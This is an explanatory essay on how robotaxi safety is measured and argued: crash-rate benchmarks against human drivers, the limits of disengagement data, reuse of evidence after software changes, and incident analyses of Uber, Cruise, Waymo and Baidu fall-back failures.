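*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the validity of comparing crashes per mile depends on how researchers construct the human benchmark, on geography and on the operational design domain. For its human benchmark, Waymo takes crashes from police records and mileage from state traffic data, counting only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and excluding freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes per mile, Waymo weights each district by its share of Waymo's own mileage.

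It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the fair one to compare with a robotaxi's, because the first would make a robotaxi that crashed equally often look twice as bad as a human driver.

Crash reporting is harder to match between robotaxis and human drivers. Robotaxi companies have had to tell the US road safety regulator about minor scrapes that most people would never report, which is one reason Waymo concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. Official estimates suggest that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would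 be 74 per cent instead of 82.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent.

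Allowing only for chance, the true reduction would be between about 60 and 76 per cent. Deciding which crashes to count adds uncertainty, but the researchers would have had to leave out about 140 reportable crashes by mistake for the two rates to be equal. For injuries alone, the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The institute relied on Waymo for the mileage and on companies' descriptions of their crashes, so its study checks the method more than the raw data.

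The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes there, its largest. IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in police-reportable crashes, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. If the city's police record few minor collisions, human drivers will appear safer than they are. For this reason, injury crashes are probably a better basis for comparing cities.

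### Criticisms of the comparison

Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats probably don't explain most of the effect.

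Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from current traffic, and that no one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If such drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs.

Insurance data help account for differences in the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for all human drivers and 86 per cent lower than for drivers of recent models. Bodily injury claims were 92 and 90 per cent lower, respectively. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it was not independent.

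Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also raised the restriction to mapped city streets, and this concern cannot be answered in the same way. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark makes the comparison fair but provides no evidence about freeway driving, where Waymo acknowledges that it has only limited miles so far. The cities also have almost no snow, and Waymo cannot use its mileage data to match the time of day.

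Driving records also give some evidence about false stops, because a car that often brakes for no reason should be rear-ended often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, while Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Any false stops have therefore not raised the rate at which Waymo's cars are rear-ended above the human level. The first reduction may be smaller because unexpected braking still causes some crashes, or only because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

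A false stop can also cause a crash that Waymo's comparison leaves out. If a robotaxi brakes and the car behind it swerves into a third car, the robotaxi may not touch either one. Waymo excludes crashes in which its vehicle made no contact because police databases of human crashes also omit vehicles that seem uninvolved. This treats robotaxis and human drivers alike, but if robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do, the comparison will not show it.

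### Other operators

IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies except Waymo. These counts include supervised driving, and no one can calculate crash rates from them because the companies do not publish their mileage. Zoox may have had fewer crashes than Waymo because it drove more safely or because it drove less.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crash each system has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports, and states that the results cannot show whether a company crashes more or less often. One kind of crash can make up a larger share of the total even when it happens less often. In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear collisions make up 48 per cent of its injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88 of these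 collisions, fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers, but the share is larger because other kinds of crash were even further below the expected number.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

The most widely published statistic for test cars with a safety driver is the number of disengagements, events in which the driver takes over or the system hands back control. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so they seem to allow an estimate of reliability after far fewer miles.

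Takeover rates measure the driver and the company's instructions as well as the car. Suppose two identical cars each get into real danger once in 50,000 miles. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over every 1,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait for clear danger, and they take over every 25,000 miles. The second car looks 25 times more reliable, although its passengers are probably at greater risk.

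Zhao and colleagues add that drivers may miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so the number of takeovers can fall faster than the danger. A company can also lower the number by discouraging takeovers.

A falling trend in disengagements does not guarantee safety either. Zhao's team had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and predicted later counts well enough to help plan road tests. They argue against using such predictions to judge safety, because the latest update may be worse than the previous version, and the models would continue the old trend until new failures revealed the change.

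### What a log has to record

Even a complete count of failures can support too strong a claim if it leaves out their type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) analysed a safety monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. They compared an assessor who knows only the number of failures with one who also knows the type of each.

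If there are no failures, both assessors need the same number of clean decisions. After a single failure, their requirements differ. In one worst case, the assessor who knows the type of failure loses all confidence, and no amount of further clean operation restores it. The prior knowledge in that case limits only the total failure rate, so it allows for a good monitor that never misses a hazard, and a missed hazard rules out that possibility. The assessor who knows only that a failure occurred cannot rule it out, and regains confidence after a finite number of clean decisions.

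The gap is smaller if the assessor has evidence that even a good monitor has some minimum rate of each kind of failure. In one example, recovery then took about 10¹³ clean decisions, still about a thousand times more than with the untyped data. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest.

Needless interventions are also hard to identify. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the log doesn't show whether the braking was needed. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, so the number of needless interventions they count depends on the simulation. A missed hazard is easier to recognise, because the car continues and the danger appears in the recording.

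Salako and Muhammad also examined the assumption that one decision doesn't affect the next. If the assessor doubts this assumption, a very long run without errors eventually reduces the worst-case confidence, because the monitor may only have had a long spell of easy conditions.

### When the car or the city changes

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to an engineering mailing list, quotes a message in which Strigini makes this point about the RAND study. Developers change their software often, and each change raises the question of how much of the old record still applies.

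Suppose a company with Waymo's recent mileage, about 17 million miles a month, released new driving software every month. A month without a death would show only that the new version causes fewer than about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. Injury crashes are more common than deaths, so a month is enough to show an improvement over human drivers. At Waymo's present injury-crash rate, the fleet would have about 11 in that month, compared with 63 at the human rate.

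Waymo combines the driving records of all its software versions. It points out that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers commonly pool versions when they study other safety technology. It uses separate tests and a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. This approach is reasonable, but the 82 per cent figure is an average across past versions, and the version on the road today could be better or worse.

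Zhao and colleagues calculated how much old evidence can carry over. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than a human driver. The extra distance for version B depends on how sure the assessor is that B is at least as safe as A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
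| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80 per cent, B needs more miles than A did from the start. This is because the assessor of A began with 90 per cent confidence that it met a very strict goal, while the assessor of B believes only that it is probably no worse than A.

The same mathematics applies when a car is used in another city or season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that had driven safely in winter and would now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult situations made up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the researchers put their confidence that summer was no more dangerous at 90 per cent. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure could then replace about 120 summer ones.

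Additional winter driving adds less and less confidence in a vehicle's reliability, because it cannot settle whether the vehicle fails more often in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that, with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, a thousand winter ones raised confidence that the failure rate was acceptable from 84 to 90 per cent. They kept the software fixed and left updates to later work.

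### Security patches and learning cars

A developer can postpone most updates until testing is complete, but may have to release a security patch sooner because the fleet is open to attack during testing. Releasing the patch early puts software on the road that has no driving record.

A common compromise is to install a security patch on part of the fleet first. A tenth of a fleet the size of Waymo's would drive about 390,000 miles in a week. If the patch doubled the injury crash rate, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of no injury crash in that week, and if it raised the rate tenfold, a 7 per cent chance. Meanwhile, the rest of the fleet would remain vulnerable, and attackers might find the flaw by comparing the patched and unpatched software.

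Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping the radio and its security software separate from the driving software. If a patch to the radio cannot change how the car brakes or steers, the assessor can justifiably be close to 100 per cent confident that the new version drives no worse, and most of the driving record still applies to it. The assessor also needs evidence that the separation works, because a patch that uses more of a shared processor could delay braking without changing the driving code.

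Retraining a neural network is a much larger change. Adding pictures of cyclists at night may make the network worse at recognising lorries by day, because it uses the same parameters for both. An unchanged, verified monitor limits the damage, and Zhao and colleagues accept this as a possible reason to treat the failure rate as constant. They also warn that a retrained network makes different mistakes, which the monitor may catch less often than the old ones.

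If cars learned while they drove, each car's system would keep changing from mile to mile, and a thousand cars learning separately would become a thousand different systems. Dividing Waymo's whole record among them would give each about 271,000 miles, too few even to show that it met the human injury rate in Kalra and Paddock's table. This is a strong statistical reason for the rule that Fernández Llorca and Gómez support, that cars should learn only between releases. Developers can then freeze each version, test it and install it in every car.

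### Conditions that an attacker chooses

A failure rate predicts future failures only if future conditions resemble those in the record. An attacker looks for conditions unlike those in the record. For example, a printed pattern that makes a detector miss a stop sign may never occur in ordinary traffic, so 271 million miles driven without encountering it don't show how the car would respond to it.

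How much a driving record can show about resilience to attack depends on how many attacks it contains. Like ten passes in a simulator, ten failed attempts at the same attack would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent. A record with no attempts sets no upper limit on that rate. Years of ordinary driving by Jeep owners did not expose the vulnerability that Miller and Valasek used in 2015.

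Attacks can also affect many cars at once, whereas the miles calculation treats failures as independent. Suppose a fleet drives 10 billion miles without a death. That record would support a claim that its death rate is about 36 times lower than the human rate. If an intruder then disables the brakes of 1,000 cars in one afternoon and kills 100 people, the fleet's overall rate becomes one death per 100 million miles, only slightly below the human rate.

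Companies could record attempted attacks and report how often they succeeded. Such a record would be useful, but it would not reliably predict the success of future attacks, because attackers change their methods after a failure and repeat the ones that work. If attacks using last year's stickers rarely succeeded, that would be little evidence that a car could withstand a new pattern that someone had already tested on the same model.

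## What incidents reveal about fall-back plans

An incident report reconstructs one failure in detail, sometimes second by second. This can help explain the failure, which a crash rate cannot do, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. Incident reports are especially useful for studying fall-backs, because some fall-back manoeuvres are so rare that few other records of them exist. The quality of the evidence varies widely. Federal investigators examined the oldest case below, but much of what is known about the newer ones comes from the companies involved or the press.

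### Uber in Tempe: a delay to prevent false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

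The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in 28 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
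| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

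When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's emergency rule took effect. An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up by more than 5 m/s² every second. The rule had three steps:

1. The software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator.
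2. If the hazard was still there and braking within the two limits could prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

The third step applied in Tempe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. That count doesn't show how many of those collisions followed a needless stop, but it makes the worry understandable. The delay was a much longer version of the rule that a car should brake only after two consecutive detections, and at 43 mph the car travelled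 19 metres during it.

However, the delay was not the main reason the car failed to stop. By the time it began, the changing classifications had used up more than four seconds and the car was only about 22 metres from the woman. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 17 mph, but Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have raised that to 30 mph or more. The NTSB also criticised the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, because a slower impact is less likely to kill.

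Uber had removed another layer of protection by switching off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Volvo's system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the result is probably optimistic. In the 17 successful runs, slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear, so a car can sometimes avoid a pedestrian even when it starts braking too late to stop.

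After the crash, Uber made its software keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. It also allowed full braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, left Volvo's system switched on and put a second person in each car. It shortened the one-second delay in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, and the NTSB relied on its word. If that is right, Uber had found a better trade-off between missed hazards and false stops, probably because its perception software had improved in the meantime.

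### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She was seriously injured but survived.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the software had tracked both the woman and the other car accurately before the first collision. It then misclassified the robotaxi's collision with her as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two further errors, about where the woman was and where the robotaxi was.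 Exponent found no fault in the sensors.

The fall-back worked as designed, but a wrong classification triggered it. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane and protects the passengers from a second collision, but it is very dangerous if someone is under the car. Cruise's design therefore had to weigh the risk of blocking traffic against the risk of moving when the software had not located everyone nearby.

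A cautious rule would keep a car stopped if a pedestrian the software was tracking disappears just before an impact. That would have kept this car still, but it would also leave cars standing in traffic after harmless bumps whenever the software lost track of a bystander. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* quotes Exponent's view that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A human driver can get out and look under the car, but a robotaxi needs a sensor or a remote assistant with a suitable camera view to do the same check.

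Cruise said in January 2024 that it had updated its software to deal with the underlying problems, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that the suspension was partly because it had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. By the time of that meeting, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct. The omission matters because regulators often depend on a company's recordings to find out what a fall-back did.

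### Waymo in San Francisco: a queue for remote assistance

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits at the junction until someone answers.

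Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sent the cars to park or return to their depots.

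Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo pointed out that traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stops. The total is therefore an upper limit on the number of long waits for confirmation at dark signals that met the regulator's definition.

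An example with invented figures shows how such a queue forms. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every three hours, which makes 800/180 = 4.4 requests a minute across the fleet, so the company has nine times the staff it needs.

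Then the traffic lights go out, and each moving car sends a request every 15 minutes. That makes 800/15 = 53 requests a minute, 13 more than the assistants can answer, so the number of waiting cars grows. Waiting cars do not reach new junctions, however, so they send no further requests. With N cars waiting, the requests match the answers when

(800 − N)/15 = 40

This gives N = 200. The queue stops growing only once a quarter of the fleet is standing still, and the average wait is then 200/40 = 5 minutes. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

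| Situation | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds per answer, a request every 15 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| The same, but 45 seconds per answer | 400 | 15 minutes |
| 30 seconds per answer, but one answer in five goes to a car that can't move | 320 | 10 minutes |
| 30 seconds per answer, a request every 30 minutes | 13 | 30 seconds |

Answers may well take longer in a power cut because the assistant sees an unusually crowded junction. Even when a car receives its answer, another robotaxi waiting in front may block it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the outage showed robotaxis blocking one another. He suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

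Smith wrote most of his comments before Waymo explained the delay, and he also considered whether the power cut had disrupted the mobile network or the cars had rejected everything the assistants recommended. Waymo's account of a backlog makes overload the most likely explanation.

Caution conflicted with reliability here. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was small, to avoid wrong decisions at unusual junctions, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each check made one crossing safer but used some of the assistants' time, which all the cars shared. Hiring more assistants would help, but in the example, keeping up would take 27 people if each answer took 30 seconds and 40 if it took 45, and nearly all of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

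Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there proceed with fewer checks, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This change, which corresponds to the last row of the table, removes some human checks, so the cars' own accuracy at dark junctions matters more. During the outage, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of these junctions. Eleven months later, Waymo issued a recall because its cars did not always obey officers' hand signals.

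The outage also raised the question of what counts as a fall-back. Smith argues that a car is a Level 4 system if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. For four years he has pressed for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition, and he regrets the move towards the term "mitigated risk condition".

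### Baidu in Wuhan: at least 100 cars stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and later reported no injuries. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists at least 100 affected vehicles, some of them on elevated roads.

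Police called the cause a suspected system failure, and Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese technology outlet 数智研究社, attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. This fits a passenger's account that customer service blamed a network fault, but no investigator has confirmed this explanation.

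If the commentary is right, the cars did what Baidu designed them to do. Stopping after losing contact is a defensible rule for a single car on a quiet street, because without contact nobody can help the car if it meets something it cannot handle. On a ring road in the evening, the same rule leaves cars stopped in fast traffic, and 数智研究社 reports several rear-end collisions. The rule also makes every car's reliability depend on the connection to one platform.

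The same fault seems to have overloaded or disabled passenger support. One passenger waited about ten minutes, reached customer service through the emergency button and got out. Another was stuck for nearly two hours on an elevated road, where getting out was dangerous, until police arrived. Passengers' ability to leave safely is part of a fall-back plan, and it depends on where the car stops.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day and resumed it in August, in a few districts away from the busiest parts of the city. The incident also affected other companies. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the incident and had resumed them by 23 July. Momenta, a competitor, obtained a test licence in Shenzhen after the freeze, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026).

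The final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, addresses the suspected cause. It requires the car to find a reasonable course of action with its own equipment when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Baidu would then have to show that a car can, for example, leave a ring road without help. This fall-back is harder to design and verify than stopping in lane because the car has to steer and find a safe place.

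### Waymo on freeways: closed lanes and two recalls

CBT News reports that a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to respond to signs closing a freeway ramp on 11 April 2026, that eight further incidents followed there on 19 April, and that seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems. The recall letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) describes software that could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue driving at speed. From 16 June Waymo installed an update meant to keep cars out of such zones and to detect when they were already in one.

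The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

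Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If the incidents were independent and the update had no effect, there would still have been a 65 per cent chance of two days without one, so the incident-free weekend after the update was no evidence that it worked. The three cars on 9 November almost certainly did not fail independently, because at the autumn's average rate, three or more unrelated incidents would fall on the same day only about once in 700 days. The seven cars in May also suggest that cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same closure.

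The day after the three cars entered the closed lanes, a Waymo encountered a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold traffic back. The Waymo tried to overtake on the shoulder until police blocked its way. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that even a driver who has never seen this manoeuvre will usually slow down and stay behind the police car.

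Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. California's DMV nevertheless banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because construction crews were at work in the closed lanes. On 17 November Waymo said it had stopped using freeways nationwide, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026).

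Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other junctions where a person directs traffic, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers reported on 30 November that one of the recalls still had no fix.

These incidents differ from the earlier ones because the cars kept moving when they should have stopped or turned away. A designer has good reason to make a car stop on a freeway only when the evidence is strong, because a false stop there can cause a high-speed collision from behind. But stray cones and ambiguous signs are common near roadworks, and a car that ignores weak evidence of a closure may end up among the workers. Stopping there may leave it in the way of construction vehicles, and driving on puts the workers at risk.

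Waymo's interim remedy was to remove freeways from the cars' operational design domain. This fleet-wide fall-back is easy to verify, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But it makes journeys longer and stops Waymo from adding to its limited record of driverless freeway miles, so the company will have to rely more on simulation and supervised driving to show that a repair works.

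### Fall-backs that worked unnoticed

None of these cases gives a failure rate. Calculating one from Uber's test route in Tempe, for example, would exaggerate the risk, since the route is of interest only because someone died there, and the calculation would leave out the rest of Uber's test driving. The NTSB noted that Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles in all. One death in that distance would be about 160 times the national rate.

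Successful fall-backs are even harder to count, because a car that pulls over safely after a collision rarely makes the news. Suppose a company's cars have 1,000 minor side impacts, and pulling over afterwards prevents ten further collisions but in one case drags a trapped pedestrian. Investigators will report on the pedestrian but not on the prevented collisions. If the company responds by making its cars stay where they are after every impact, it may injure more people.

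To choose between the two manoeuvres, the company would need a record of every time a car used either one and what happened next. Unusually, Waymo published some such figures for the San Francisco outage. They include 7,000 successful crossings but no matching count of failures, because the 1,593 stops include some with other causes.

Crash statistics can also omit fall-back failures. Waymo's closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they would not raise its crash rate even if the comparison with human drivers included freeways. A blocked ambulance would not appear in that comparison either.

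### When a whole fleet stops

Engineers usually judge a stop one car at a time, comparing how likely another vehicle is to hit the stationary car with the danger of driving on. This works if the cars stop at different times and places. In San Francisco and Wuhan, a single cause stopped many cars at once, which created dangers that no single stop would have.

Suppose nine robotaxis are waiting for help in a city with 3,000 junctions, each at a different junction. A fire engine that crosses 20 junctions has about a 6 per cent chance of meeting one. If a power cut leaves 200 robotaxis waiting in an area with 1,000 junctions, the chance is 99 per cent. Each car behaves exactly as before, and most fire engines can get round one stationary car, but they will now lose time at several junctions, in streets already congested because the traffic lights are out.

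Whatever disables the main system can also disable its fall-back. Waymo had begun recalling cars to its depots at about 3 pm on the day of the outage because its own buildings had lost power. Retrieval crews also have to drive through congestion that the stopped cars have worsened. Waymo knows of two cases where emergency workers moved its cars themselves, and Smith regards such work as an unpaid public contribution to the development of robotaxis.

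Smoke can affect every car near a large fire in the same way. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall in July 2026 over how its vehicles behaved at a smoke-filled scene.

People can also stop robotaxis on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car has good reason to stop when an object is blocking its sensors or might fall into the road, and the protesters needed no technical skill to exploit this. Each cone stops only one car, so the effect depends on the number of protesters. But if cars stop whenever they lose their connection, someone who disables the platform they all use could stop the entire fleet.

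Designers can limit such failures by giving cars a way to leave the road without help, as the Chinese draft requires, or by dividing the fleet between separate networks and platforms. They can also install updates on a few cars at a time, so that a faulty update does not stop the whole fleet. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by the cars themselves. In a news report, the safety researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman argue that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size (LexisNexis, 2025).

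Koopman was thinking of a strong earthquake, which could cut the power, damage the mobile network and block streets within a minute. The cars would then need more remote assistance, but fewer of them could receive it, and emergency services would need the same streets.

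## How safety cases, standards and approval rules weigh the evidence

A company needs grounds for trusting its fall-backs before it puts cars on the road, so it cannot wait for incidents to reveal their faults. Its proofs, test results and driving records each cover only part of the question, and a safety case combines them as evidence. The safety case contains claims that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops safely if its main computer fails", and arguments for why the evidence, if sound, makes those claims believable. Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence.

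### A safety case for one failure

Suppose a robotaxi drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h, and its maker claims that it reaches a minimal risk condition after losing its main computer. Every 0.05 seconds, the main computer sends a back-up computer a signal that it is working (a heartbeat) and a stopping path that it has checked for obstacles. If three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the back-up takes over and brakes at 4 m/s² along the last path it received.

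The takeover takes up to 0.15 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.05 seconds to respond. At 50 km/h the car covers 2.8 metres in that time and 24.1 metres while braking, so the path has to be clear for 27 metres. The maker could support its claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| The back-up takes over within 0.15 seconds of the last heartbeat | A check of every possible order of events in the takeover software | Proof |
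| The path is clear for 27 metres | A proof for stationary obstacles and simulated runs with moving ones | Proof and tests |
| The brakes and steering work without the main computer | 300 trials in which engineers cut the computer's power, all successful | Tests |
| Standing in lane on these streets is an acceptable risk | Traffic speeds, crash records and a comparison with pulling over | Judgement |

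If the brakes and steering work in all 300 tests in which the main computer is lost, the statistics used for driving records give 95 per cent confidence that the brakes or steering fail after fewer than 1 per cent of such losses. If the main computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the computer and the brakes or steering would then fail together less than once in a million hours.

That multiplication depends on the trials resembling real failures. Cutting the power stops a computer completely, but an overheating computer might keep sending heartbeats while producing wrong results, and none of the 300 trials would have included that.

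Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, so no test can settle the last claim. A reviewer might accept a car stopping in its lane on a quiet street but not on a fast ring road. The maker would then have to keep the car off the ring road or build a back-up system that can pull over.

### A security assumption inside a safety claim

The claim about takeover time assumes that only the main computer can send heartbeats. An intruder with access to the in-vehicle network might send false heartbeats and then disable the main computer. The back-up would not take over, and nothing would control the car. The proof would still be correct, and all 300 trials would still succeed, because the heartbeats stopped in every trial.

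The failure rate of the main computer also depends on the security assumption that no intruder can switch it off remotely. If each car's computer fails once per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars on the road will have one car stop about every ten hours. An intruder who can switch off the computers remotely could stop all 1,000 cars in the same minute. The reviewer who accepted a single stop in lane had not considered this.

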